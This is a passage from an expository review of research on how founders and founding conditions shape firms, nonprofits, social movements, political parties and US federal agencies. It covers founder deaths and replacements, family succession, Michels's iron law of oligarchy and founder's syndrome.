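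Researchers can test this idea if they name the sensitive periods before looking at the results, then compare them with ordinary years. For example, changes in outside conditions during a merger should have longer-lasting effects than equally large changes between mergers. Geroski and colleagues made a similar comparison for the founding year. Later changes in the share of graduates had little effect, which supports a founding imprint. The result for economic growth was less clear, because current growth mattered about as much as growth in the founding year. Nobody seems to have run an equally large test for mergers, crises or changes of leadership, so the case for later imprints is much weaker than the case for founding ones.

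The evidence on what speeds or slows the decay of imprints is also uneven, and most of it comes from firms whose managers chose the condition being studied.

| Condition | Likely effect on the founding imprint | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Founders remain in the firm or keep a large stake | Slower decay | Moderate: Boeker and *Set in Stone* agree, but founders may stay where little needs to change |
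| A chief executive arrives from outside | Faster decay | Moderate: blueprints changed more often at such firms in Silicon Valley, but boards may hire outsiders in order to bring change |
| Poor results | Faster decay | Moderate: several studies agree, but firms in trouble change many things at once |
| Past success | Slower decay, even when conditions change | Limited |
| Help from outsiders who never shared the original surroundings | Faster decay | Limited: one survey of 67 firms, which chose their own partners |
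| Original staff and structure remain | Slower decay | Limited: plausible in Lithuania, but hard to separate from other causes |
| A later position that reinforces the founding habit | Slower decay, or growth | Limited: one study of venture capital firms |
| New conditions give an old skill another use | The skill lasts, with a different purpose | Moderate for banks, limited elsewhere |
| A listing, merger or crisis | A new layer, which may cover or alter the old one | Weak: few studies compare these periods with ordinary years |

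## What happens to a company when its founder leaves?

Most founders who raise venture capital lose control of their company, even if it succeeds. *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) starts with more than 18,000 start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1990 and 2012 and examines a random sample of those that went public. A founder was still chief executive at 41 percent of these companies when they listed and at 21 percent three years later. Few had enough votes to hold the job securely. A founder who was chief executive held at least 30 percent of the votes, together with any cofounders, at only about 7 percent of all the companies in the sample when they listed and 2.5 percent three years later.

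Many successful start-ups never list, because their investors sell them to another company. Among start-ups funded by 2002, a founder accepting venture capital for the first time had about a 3 percent chance of later running a listed company for at least three years, and a 0.4 percent chance of doing so with enough voting power to control it. Among the companies that listed, founders who had earned the most for their investors were no more likely than others to keep control, and by some of Broughman and Fried's estimates they were less likely. Any influence founders have on companies like these usually has to continue after they leave.

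### Are founder-led companies better?

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founders ran about 11 percent of the largest listed American companies. An investor who held shares in all of these founder-run companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3 percent a year, or by 4.4 percent after accounting for other characteristics of the companies and their chief executives. Founder-run companies also spent more on research and equipment than the others.

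*Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) found that companies a founder both owned and ran scored lower on management practices than other companies. Interviewers asked plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in 32 countries about 18 practices, such as how they monitored production and whom they promoted, and scored each practice from 1 to 5 without telling the managers. The founders' companies averaged 2.5, compared with nearly 3 for the rest. Within countries the gap was 0.41 standard deviations, but it shrank to 0.14 when the researchers compared companies of similar size, age, industry and workforce.

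The founder-run companies were also about 9 percent less productive, though their management scores accounted for only about an eighth of that difference. Scores rose at the founder-run companies that had passed to another type of ownership by a later interview, while changes of ownership at other companies made no clear difference. The largest gains came where the founder remained the main owner but handed the top job to an outside manager. This suggests that the founder's role in daily management caused the lower scores, although founders may step aside just when a company is ready to improve.

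Both results can be right, partly because they come from different kinds of companies. The founders in Fahlenbrach's study still had their jobs at large listed companies, which most founders have already left. The founders in the survey owned more than a quarter of the shares, so they were hard to remove.

The two studies also measured different things. A share's return depends on how a company does relative to what investors expected. Suppose investors distrust a founder's informal methods and value the company at $80 million, while they value an otherwise similar company at $100 million. If the founder's company turns out to be worth $90 million and the other $100 million, the founder's shareholders earn 12.5 percent and the others earn nothing, even though the founder's company is still worth less. A founder may also choose research projects well but supervise a factory badly. Neither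 study shows how the same company would have done under someone else.

### When investors replace the founder

In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, Thompson and Chen (2015) studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and proposed that founders leave partly because their ability doesn't match the quality of the business. If so, replacements should be most common among the worst- and best-performing firms, and the new manager may be more or less able than the founder.

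When boards replace founders mostly at troubled start-ups, a helpful change can look harmful. In a hypothetical set of 100 troubled start-ups and 100 healthy ones, replacing the founder raises the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent in the troubled group and from 50 to 60 percent in the healthy group. If boards replace 80 founders in the troubled group and 20 in the healthy one, 28 percent of the start-ups with a new leader will succeed, compared with 42 percent of those that kept their founder, even though replacement helped in both groups.

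In the raw data on American start-ups with venture funding, those that replaced a founder did worse. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) found that replacement itself improved performance. To isolate its effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Where courts enforce these agreements strictly, fewer experienced executives are free to take over a start-up. Fourteen states changed their rules between 1995 and 2016, which altered the supply of possible successors for reasons unrelated to any one founder's ability.

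This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the laws may also have affected how easily a start-up could hire engineers and how easily its staff could leave for a competitor. And the estimate covers only founders whom investors would replace if they could find someone suitable. In the Stanford project, too, companies that brought in outside chief executives were not clearly more likely to fail if they kept the founder's blueprint.

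### When a founder dies

Founders who die include both those whom investors would have kept and those they would have replaced. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) began with 16,127 Norwegian companies, each with at least one employee and a founder who initially owned more than half the shares. The founders of 205 of these companies died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of the 205 to a similar company that had started in the same year and whose founder lived.

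The founder's death reduced the company's chance of survival by about 25 percent. Sales fell sharply, and employment fell less. Becker and Hvide had expected the dip to be temporary, but they saw no sign of recovery even four or five years later. Bankruptcies doubled. In Norway, bankruptcy usually means that creditors have taken over, which suggests that heirs were not just closing companies the founder had kept going for pleasure.

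Any company might suffer if its leader died suddenly, whether or not that person had founded it. Becker and Hvide therefore compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not, and found that the founders' deaths did much more harm. The upheaval of changing leaders could explain that difference only if it is worse when the leader is a founder.

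The researchers later expanded the study to 73,000 companies and about 1,500 deaths of people who had initially owned at least 10 percent of a company. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* reports that the main effect on small start-ups was a lower chance of survival, while sales at larger ones fell by an average of 60 percent. The effect was weaker if the founder had provided money but had not worked in the company. Medeiros (2021) found something similar in Brazil, where a founder's death made a start-up 7 percentage points more likely to default on its debt, mainly if the founder had also been a manager. The companies were therefore hurt largely by losing the founder's work, and not just an owner.

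### The rest of the first-year team

Founders are only a few of the people present at the start. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used American payroll and tax records to study everyone who worked at a start-up in its first year. Because the records don't identify founders directly, the researchers used pay and ownership to identify them. For corporations, they counted the three best-paid people as founders if they had been there from the first quarter. For businesses with a single legal owner, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They classed everyone else on the first year's payroll as an early joiner.

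The study identified about 25,000 start-ups in which one member of this team had died at 60 or younger during the company's first six years. It matched each with a "twin" that had started in the same year, state and detailed industry and had the same legal form. Because a death is more likely in a larger or older team, the twins also had similar numbers of first-year staff still at work, with a similar average age.

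The researchers then compared how much each company changed after the death with how much its twin changed over the same period. If a company grew from 20 employees to 22 (10 percent) while its twin grew from 20 to 24 (20 percent), the 10-point difference would count as the effect of the death. This method removes any fixed difference between the two companies. It would be misleading if they had already been following different trends, but their employment and revenue had moved in parallel before the deaths.

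| Who died | Company's age at the death | Effect on employment | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0–5 years | −25% | −29% |
| Founder | 6–11 years | −24% | −28% |
| Early joiner | 0–5 years | −6% | −6% |
| Early joiner | 6–11 years | −10% | −10% |

Much of the harm from losing a founder came from companies that closed. A company was about 26 percent more likely to close within a year of a founder's death, and 2 percent more likely after an early joiner's. Among companies that stayed open, employment fell by 6.9 percent after a founder's death and 3.5 percent after an early joiner's. The researchers may have misclassified some owners as early joiners, but they estimate this was possible in only about 8 percent of corporations.

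The losses after an early joiner's death lasted at least ten years. When the person who died had joined in the company's second year, the harm was smaller and temporary. Choi and colleagues say these companies recovered in two to three years, but their year-by-year estimates show only that the effect peaked within two years and was indistinguishable from zero by the fifth.

In a company of 16 people, 6 percent is about one job, so the companies may never have filled the vacancy. But the death of a second-year hire leaves a vacancy too. Grief could also explain the losses, but it would probably fade within ten years. The losses were larger when the person who died had earned more before joining, which would not obviously be true of grief.

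Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to "organization capital", meaning a company's own routines, practices and unwritten knowledge. In support of this, an early joiner's death did about twice as much damage in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where a company depends on its relationships with particular customers. A death also did more damage when few of the original team remained. There was no such difference between high-tech and other industries.

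The effect of losing an early joiner was larger in older companies, perhaps because these employees had built up knowledge over time or because the least valuable early joiners had already left. Early joiners with low previous earnings did tend to leave first, but so did founders with low previous earnings, and the effect of losing a founder was no larger in older companies.

These results are strong evidence that first-year employees matter, but not that their norms outlive them. If everything an early employee knew had passed into the company's routines, her colleagues could have carried on without her and the loss would have been brief. A lasting loss implies that she had not passed on some of her know-how. Suppose an early saleswoman knows what each customer worries about and also introduces a rule against discounts. When she dies, the company loses her knowledge of the customers, but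 the rule may last another thirty years. Revenue would fall whether or not the company kept her rule, so a study of jobs and revenue cannot show whether it did.

### Change and departures after a founder's death

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, came closer to measuring whether a company sticks to its original course. They compared American start-ups that had lost a founder to an early death with similar ones that had not, and recorded whether each company changed industry or location. The companies that had lost a founder changed less, especially if the founder had died during a recession.

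Summaries of the study differ on the size of the effect. *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, from Rice Business, reports a drop of about 24 percent in the chance of a major change, while one of the researchers put the drop at about 50 percent in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. The deaths of non-founders had no meaningful effect on change.

Kim and Kim argue that founders can bring together the people and money that a change requires. Without a founder, a company may not change because nobody has the authority to change it. Change fell less after a founder left if that founder had long experience in the same industry, so some founders do hold their companies to the original plan.

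This seems to conflict with *Set in Stone*, which found that a company's early culture faded faster after its founders left. But a company's industry and culture can change independently. For example, a founder can move a company into a new industry and still run it in the old way.

A founder's death also makes employees leave. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), which likewise used early deaths in American census data, found that staff turnover rose afterwards. It rose more in older and larger start-ups, although founders might be expected to matter less to employees as a company grows. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked with the founder longer and among those of the same sex as the founder.

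A founding norm that would have survived the founder's death may disappear when these colleagues leave too. Their departures may also explain part of the lasting fall in sales and employment, since the company must replace several experienced employees as well as its founder.

### Passing the company to an heir

Some founders try to keep the company in the family. Family successors are hard to compare with outsiders because founders may be keener to leave a thriving company to a child. *All in the Family?* (Lemos and Scur, 2018) used the sex of the founder's or family chief executive's children as an instrument for family succession. Among those with the same number of children, having at least one son made a relative about 30 percentage points more likely to get the job.

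Lemos and Scur's main sample covered 810 manufacturers in Latin America and Europe. Handing the company to a relative lowered its score for management practices by 0.8 standard deviations, which they estimate would reduce productivity by 5 to 10 percent. They cite earlier Danish research by Morten Bennedsen and colleagues, which used a similar method and found that family succession reduced performance. The method would give misleading results if having a son also changed how the founder ran the company before the succession, for example by making him avoid risks to have something to pass on.

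Family heirs had less education on average, but that did not account for the whole gap. Lemos and Scur suggest that heirs also inherit an unwritten promise of secure jobs. An heir who fired people would damage the family's reputation, so heirs have less reason to monitor closely who works hard. If they are right, one founding norm survives the change of leader and helps explain the poor scores. They inferred these promises rather than observing them directly, relying partly on patterns among companies that carry the family's name, whose owners have more reputation to lose.

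In Norwegian family firms, the prospect of conflict among heirs influenced whether founders left the company to one heir or several, how long it stayed in the family, how much it invested and how fast it grew. Bērziņš and Žaldokas (2022), in *Conflicts in Private Family Firms*, used founders' past divorces and separations as a sign that their heirs were more likely to quarrel.

Relatives are not always a handicap. In Becker and Hvide's first study, companies that a founder had owned jointly with a relative from the start seemed to cope better with the founder's death. The finding is tentative, because fewer than 6 percent of the companies had such joint ownership. But it is plausible, since a relative who has helped run the business for years is in a very different position from one who takes over only because of the family connection.

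### Why deaths and replacements point in different directions

Ewens and Marx found that replacing founders helps, while the studies of founders' deaths found that losing them does lasting harm. The difference makes sense if founders vary widely in how much they contribute. If losing the founder would reduce sales by 20 percent at seven companies out of ten and raise them by 20 percent at the other three, random deaths would reduce sales by 8 percent on average. Boards that replaced only the three unhelpful founders would raise sales at those companies by 20 percent.

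Share prices provide direct evidence of this variation. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Adjusted for market movements, share prices fell by an average of 1 percent over the four days around the announcement, too small a change to distinguish from zero. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 percent.

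Age made a large difference, particularly for founders. The share price fell by an average of 5.9 percent when a founder younger than 59 died, and rose by 7 percent when a founder older than 65 died. Investors evidently thought that many of the older founders should already have left. Jenter and colleagues suggest that these founders were entrenched, meaning that the board could not easily remove them. Nonprofits call this problem founder's syndrome. Each group included few founders, so the exact figures are uncertain.

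Investors' reactions helped predict which companies would fail. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

The companies in these studies were also at different stages. Becker and Hvide, like Choi and colleagues, mostly studied small, young businesses, where one person may design the product, know the customers and sign the checks. A listed company has more people who can take over. Even among listed companies, though, a chief executive's death reduced share prices by nearly 7 percent on average in the smallest third, but not in the largest.

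A planned replacement also differs from a sudden death because the board can look for a successor in advance, and the departing founder can stay on as a director or remain available to answer questions. At Zeiss, Abbe had two years to train Max Fischer. Jenter and colleagues also examined 297 deaths that followed an illness, which might have given companies time for a similar handover, and found no unusual change in operating performance afterwards. They don't attribute this to a handover, because a long illness can itself disrupt a company, and a chief executive who stays in office while ill has partly chosen to do so.

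## Do nonprofits and movements keep their founders' goals?

A company can stay in the same business as long as customers keep buying, but charities and movements often begin with a goal that they might reach or that might become hopeless. When either happens, their members have to decide what the organization is for. Two accounts from early twentieth-century Germany suggest that organizations can start to drift from their founders' intentions well before that point, because running an organization changes the people who run it.

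### From disciples to officials

The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three reasons people accept someone's authority: they may believe in the rules that gave that person an office, in long tradition, or in the person's exceptional gifts. He called authority based on exceptional gifts charismatic. In the pure form he describes, a charismatic leader has disciples instead of officials. The disciples have no salaries, promotions or fixed duties, and they live on gifts or plunder.

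Weber thought a movement could depend on its leader's charisma alone only while it was starting. Most followers eventually want a family life and a steady income, and the leader's staff want them most of all. When the leader dies or leaves, the group also needs a way to choose a successor, and Weber listed six. Followers can search for someone who shows the right signs, as Tibetans do for a new Dalai Lama, or they can consult an oracle or draw lots. The leader can name a successor, or the staff can choose one. The position can stay in the family, or a ritual such as consecration can transfer the charisma to someone new.

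Weber described six ways of replacing a charismatic founder, and all six make leadership depend on a procedure. He called this change "routinization". In the early church, for instance, only individual martyrs and ascetics could absolve people of mortal sins, but later any bishop or priest could. Routinization also affects recruitment, because staff who have chosen their own leader can insist on training and tests that the founder could have ignored. Some of the founder's charisma survives in the special honor that people give to the office.

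Weber drew his examples from Rome, China, medieval Europe and elsewhere without counting cases, and groups that broke up when their leader died left few records. His account is therefore a good description of what a charismatic group must do to survive, but it doesn't show how many do.

### Why a few people end up in charge

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Robert Michels made a harsher prediction about organizations founded on the principle of equality. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

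Michels describes some strict founding rules in the labor movement. Many early English trade unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. In the Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected and could not negotiate over wages without a written mandate signed by every member. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them could learn to take over.

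The party could not keep to these rules as it grew. Ten thousand people cannot meet to discuss every dispute, so they need delegates who understand the law, speak well in public and can manage money. The party therefore hired full-time officials and, from 1906, trained them at a school in Berlin. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. Officials soon knew far more about the party's business than the members meant to supervise them, and they had a livelihood to protect. Michels concluded that organization leads to oligarchy.

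An official whose job depends on the party has reason to avoid anything that might destroy it, including a revolution, and this threatens the founders' goals. Sociologists call it goal displacement when keeping the organization going replaces its original purpose.

The founders lasted much longer than the early rules. Many of the German leaders had helped create the party and had gone through the years when the anti-socialist laws restricted it. They had so much prestige that a member of eight or ten years' standing often counted as "young".

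Jacobin accepts that professional staff tend to take control of large parties, and that workers who become politicians usually stop being working class. But neither tendency is a law. Michels himself conceded in the end that democratic movements may weaken oligarchy, though he thought none could abolish it.

### The printers' union

As a graduate student in 1943, Seymour Martin Lipset found a clear exception to Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy. The International Typographical Union, which organized printers in North America, was large and old, yet it governed itself democratically. Two political parties competed for its offices, according to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*. Lipset (1988) recalled that the union's political system showed that Michels's law was not absolute.

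The union's founding helps to explain this. Local printers' unions came first, and *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) emphasizes that they valued their independence. When they formed a national union in the 1850s, they kept some of their powers. Someone who lost a national union election could still have a base in a local, with supporters and experience of office. Where a union's head office sets up the locals, the local officers are more likely to owe their positions to the national leaders.

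But many other American craft unions began as federations of locals, and most did not develop two parties. Lipset, Trow and Coleman attributed the printers' two-party system largely to their way of life. Printers often worked at night, so they spent their free time together, in clubs where they also talked about the union. Their officers earned about as much as a skilled printer, so losing an election hurt them far less than it would have hurt one of Michels's officials, who faced a return to the factory.

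The researchers also surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York, whom they selected by workshop to compare similar men in different surroundings. The survey gave good evidence of how a man's workshop affected his interest in union politics, but it could not test the founding's influence because all 434 belonged to the same union.

### How political parties begin

In *Political Parties: Organization and Power* (published in English in 1988), the Italian political scientist Angelo Panebianco proposed a general theory that the way a party forms continues to affect its organization decades later. He looked at whether the party's center built the branches or the branches came first, whether an outside body sponsored the party, and whether a charismatic leader created it.

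| How the party began | What Panebianco expected | An example |
|---|---|---|
| A central leadership set up local branches | A united leadership and a strong central organization | British Conservatives |
| Local groups formed first and then joined together | Rival factions and a weaker center | West German Christian Democrats |
| A church or union in the same country sponsored it | Members loyal to the sponsor first, and a weak party organization | British Labour Party |
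| A foreign body sponsored it | A strong organization that depends on the sponsor | French Communists |
| One leader built it around himself | A party that seldom outlives the leader | French Gaullists, who did |

The printers' union would belong in the second row, and its factions made it democratic. Such arrangements can last for more than a century. Trade unions helped found the Labour Party in 1900, and they and other affiliated groups still have half the votes at its annual conference.

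Panebianco based his theory on the histories of a few Western European parties, and he already knew how each had turned out. Parties that began differently also faced different electoral systems and rivals. His theory is more convincing about structure than about goals, because a party can keep its founding structure while its program changes completely. Labour's unions kept their votes both when the party adopted a commitment to common ownership and when it removed that commitment in 1995.

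### When the job is done

In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight the disease. Its campaign asked radio listeners to mail dimes to the White House, and the foundation later took the campaign's slogan, "March of Dimes", as its name. By 1954 it was attracting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although heart disease, cancer and tuberculosis were greater threats. In 1955, trials showed that the vaccine it had funded worked.

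The foundation had thousands of devoted volunteers and would soon have nothing for them to do. Its president, Basil O'Connor, who had led it since it began, first talked of moving into mental health. The medical campaigner Mary Lasker urged him to do so, but in an oral history at Columbia University she says he chose arthritis and birth defects, and she did not know why. Time's *Medicine* reported that O'Connor described the new plans as "many years in the making".

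David Sills, a researcher at Columbia, studied March of Dimes volunteers before the foundation had found a new purpose. He found that many of them already saw it as more than a polio charity, and he expected it to find another goal. Sociologists call such a change goal succession, to distinguish it from the goal displacement that Michels described. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* credits Sills's 1957 book with raising issues that still matter to charities.

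The foundation kept its president, its volunteers, its research grants and its way of raising small sums from millions of people. These may have influenced its choice of a new goal. It had raised money with posters of children who had polio, and it could do much the same for children with birth defects. Self-interest could explain the decision to continue, as Michels would have expected, but so could a reasonable belief that an organization this good at raising money should be put to further use.

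In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay everyone over 60 a pension of $200 a month if they retired and spent the money quickly. History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity* calls the Townsend movement by far the largest social movement of the 1930s, and arguably the main force behind Social Security's old-age pensions. The pensions Congress enacted in 1935 were much smaller than Townsend wanted, but they left his movement with less to campaign for.

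Sheldon Messinger (1955) studied the Townsend organization as the movement declined. Its leaders put more and more of their effort into keeping the organization alive, partly by selling vitamins and other products under the Townsend name, and many of the clubs became places for old people to play cards and enjoy one another's company. The Townsend plan remained the official goal, so anyone who compared only the stated goals of 1934 and 1954 would have missed these changes.

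Some organizations do keep working for a lost cause. Joseph Gusfield, in another study from 1955, found that the Woman's Christian Temperance Union went on condemning alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933, even though drinking had become respectable among the prosperous women who used to lead it. The union lost much of its old membership. The foundation's volunteers, by contrast, could stay because few people object to helping sick children.

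All three organizations are well known because they carried on. Sociologists rarely study a committee that wins its campaign and disbands, so these cases cannot show what usually happens when a goal is reached or lost.

### Early choices in Pittsburgh

Blee, in *Democracy in the Making* (2012), avoided this bias by finding activist groups as they formed. She followed more than sixty of them in Pittsburgh, including groups that failed, by going to their meetings and recording what they tried. Hudson (2013), in *Kathleen M. Blee, Democracy in the making*, reports that the groups formed between 2003 and 2007 around issues such as the Iraq war, drug abuse and animal rights.

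Founders often told Blee they wanted to create a space where people could learn together. But members saw fewer things they might do as they came to agree on what sort of group they were. Blee organizes her findings around questions that every new group answers early, often without noticing: who belongs, what the problem is, and how members should treat one another.

Suppose four students start an antiwar group and invite their friends. They meet on campus in the evening, so few parents or older residents come. Six months later the members think of themselves as a student group, and a suggestion to work with local churches sounds odd, although nobody decided to leave churches out. Topics can narrow in the same way. If a neighborhood group treats drug dealing as a matter for the police in its first few meetings, someone who raises unemployment at the tenth meeting may seem to be changing the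 subject.

Members sometimes reconsidered these choices at turning points, which Blee describes as moments when they reassessed what their group could do and became willing to change its aims or tactics. In the student group, a demonstration that drew only thirty people might prompt this, because the members would have to ask why nobody else had come. Such moments were rare, and between them the groups mostly kept the same aims and tactics.

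Blee's findings fit path dependence better than imprinting. The time and place of a first meeting need not reflect anything important in the surroundings, but they affect who comes to the second meeting, and those people affect who comes to the third. Her observations show that groups do much of the narrowing of their interests early, before most studies of organizations begin. But they cannot show how much the first choice mattered, because a group with a few hours a week has to narrow its interests somehow.

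### Recruits from different years

A movement's goals can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. Whittier (1997), in *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, studied the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 to 1992. She argues that people who join at about the same time form a lasting shared idea of who they are as activists, based on conditions inside and outside the movement when they join. Recruits who arrive a few years later meet different conditions and form a different idea, so the movement changes as they replace earlier members.

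This can happen quickly. If a fifth of the members leave each year and newcomers replace them, the original members fall to 51 percent of the membership after three years, 41 percent after four and 11 percent after ten. Even if the founding imprint on each original member were permanent, most members after four years would be people who never shared it. Companies can slow this process by hiring people who resemble the existing staff. Movements usually accept whoever turns up, and newcomers' reasons for joining reflect conditions at the time they join.

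Whittier's study covers one movement in one city. Feminists who remained active or kept in touch are easier to find twenty years later than those who drifted away, so studies like this probably overstate how consistent people are. The study still suggests why veterans of a movement can feel that it has abandoned its goals while newer members believe they are pursuing them.

### Founder's syndrome

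People who advise nonprofits worry more about founders who refuse to let anything change. PANL Perspectives defines founder's syndrome as founders keeping too much control over their organization. NVC Network's *Founders Syndrome Article* (2019) places this problem in an organization's "adolescence", when a few friends have to make room for strangers.

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) finds four signs of the syndrome in the advice literature: the founder treats the organization as a personal possession, cannot delegate, will not hand over to a successor, or clings to the original vision when others want to move on. The fourth sign applies equally to a founder who is blocking a necessary change and to one who is the only person resisting the kind of drift that Michels described.

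There is little quantitative evidence for founder's syndrome. The best-known survey, Block and Rosenberg's *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* (2002), compared founder-led nonprofits in Colorado with others in the state. Of the founder-led nonprofits, 31 percent had term limits for board members, compared with 49 percent of the others, and 80 percent held board meetings at least quarterly, compared with 87 percent. But founder-led nonprofits were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, to send out the agenda in advance and to get full participation at board meetings.

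Nonprofit Quarterly considers these results inconclusive, and gives the percentages without the number of organizations behind them, which affects whether the differences are statistically significant. With two groups of equal size, the difference in term limits would be significant with about 55 organizations per group, but the difference in meetings would require more than 200. The founder-led organizations also had smaller budgets, and small organizations of any kind tend to have fewer formal rules.

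Later research has not filled the gap. Kislenko (2022), in *Dismantling founder's syndrome*, describes the problem as "widely whispered about" but rarely analyzed. Her later guide for boards, written with Cathy Barr, drew on interviews with 34 founders and board members in Canada. The main finding was that board members did not know their responsibilities. This helps explain how a founder can keep too much control, but there was no comparison group, so it cannot show whether boards are better informed where no founder is present.

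Nonprofit Quarterly argues that founders get the blame for ordinary problems of governance. Lawrence Small showed the first two signs from the moment he arrived as head of the Smithsonian Institution in the 2000s, about 160 years after its founding. Poor succession planning is not unique to founders either. A 2010 survey found that more than half of companies could not have named a new chief executive immediately if needed. Some writers also treat denial as a symptom of founder's syndrome, which leaves an accused founder with no defense. Even writers sympathetic to the term have stretched it. *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) applies it to a charismatic director who was not a founder.

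The objection is at least partly right, since differences such as size and age explained most of the weaker management at founder-run manufacturers. They didn't explain all of it, so founders may still cause some problems beyond those that usually come with growth. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for nonprofits.

### What to do about founders

Founders are usually advised to make a clean break when they leave. The Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome* answers "No!" to the question of whether a departing founder should stay on the board. The closest thing to a test of this advice, *Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), suggests otherwise. Tuomala, Yeh and Milway drew a random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits from tax records and found 106 in which a founder had stepped down. They also surveyed board members and leaders,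 whose 538 responses included 202 organizations that had been through such a change, and interviewed 49 people at 31 organizations.

The consultancy Bridgespan Group (2018) found that the founder kept some role in 45 percent of the handovers it studied, left amicably in 31 percent, and was forced out by the board in 24 percent. Handovers were most successful when the founder kept a role and the successor came from inside the organization, and they tended to go worst when the board forced the founder out. Three-quarters of the organizations that kept the founder thought the benefits had justified the complexity.

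As in companies, though, boards mostly force founders out when there is already trouble, so these departures could go badly even if removing the founder was the right decision. The numbers are also small, since only about 48 organizations had forced their founder out if the percentages refer to the 202 in the survey.

How a founder stays on after handing over leadership may matter more than whether they stay. Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Table for Two* describes six organizations in which the founder kept working under a successor. Three founders ran the programs they knew best and three raised money. The board and founder usually agreed on limits beforehand, and the successor could end the arrangement. These terms address the obvious danger that staff will keep going to the founder for decisions, but six cases with no failures among them cannot show that the terms made the difference.

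In *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance*, Kislenko and Barr (2025) recommend a strong, engaged board above all. This is sensible because only the board can overrule a founder, but no one appears to have compared organizations that strengthened their boards with similar ones that did not. Founders also often choose the first board members, who may be especially reluctant to challenge them.

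According to Independent Sector's *Cardinali Discusses Succeeding CIS Founder, Bridgespan Research*, the Bridgespan study judged success by revenue growth, whether the successor stayed, and how well people at the organization thought it was doing. It did not measure whether the organization still pursued its founder's goal. A charity that doubled its income would have counted as a success whether it did so by sticking to its original purpose or by taking up a more popular cause.

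## How long do founding laws and first leaders shape a government agency?

Most American federal agencies take their purpose from a statute, and changing a statute normally requires the House, the Senate and the president. Lawmakers therefore use an agency's founding law to settle arguments they might lose later. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the nation's waterways because he expected a cabinet department to change course with each president. Lewis (2004) recounts in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that Truman, once president, complained that transport policy had become fragmented and came to support a single department that would answer to him.

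### Why lawmakers constrain new agencies

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) starts from the problem that a coalition passing a law has to leave many decisions to an agency and often can't reverse the ones it dislikes. Suppose the House wants factories to cut a pollutant by 40 percent, the Senate wants 50 percent and the president wants 60, and they agree on 50. If the agency then orders a cut of 55 percent, the president prefers this to 50 percent and will veto any bill that restores the original deal. If the agency orders 65 percent, all three want a lower figure, but the president will still veto anything below 55. In either case, Congress can restore the original deal only with the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

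The coalition therefore does better to constrain the agency in advance. It can write exact standards into the law if it knows what they should be. If it doesn't, it can choose procedures that favor the groups it wants to help. Some procedures set the burden of proof. The maker of a new drug had to prove it safe before selling it, but anyone who wanted to keep a chemical off the market had to prove it dangerous, which helped chemical companies. Other procedures slow the agency down. If it must announce a plan, invite comments, hold a hearing and publish its reasons, the groups behind the law have time to complain to Congress before the decision takes effect.

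McCubbins and colleagues use the term "stacking the deck" for lawmakers' choice of agency procedures that favor certain groups. They expect these procedures to reproduce the political pressures of the time when the law passed, and the agency's policies to change only as the favored groups change their minds or fade away. If so, lawmakers imprint the agency deliberately, choosing procedures that will preserve a balance of power after their own coalition has broken up.

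Terry Moe, writing in the same year, agreed that the winners try to protect their victory, but he pointed out that the losers help design the agency too. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*). Many people can block an American bill, so its supporters usually have to compromise, and opponents ask for structures that will make the agency slow or weak. The winners may also burden the agency with rules, because they fear what their rivals would do with a more flexible one after the next election.

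One of Moe's cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets workplace safety rules. The 1970 law that created it put it in the Labor Department, as unions wanted, but placed its research arm in a different department and gave appeals to an independent commission. In Moe's view, an agency can keep a weakness from its founding for decades because its opponents helped design it.

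In a commentary on the McCubbins article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that the article gave too much attention to disobedient agencies and too little to later legislatures. Reducing one danger increases the other, because an agency that closely obeys the Congress that created it will probably obey the next one too, while the independence to ignore the next Congress would also let it ignore its creators.

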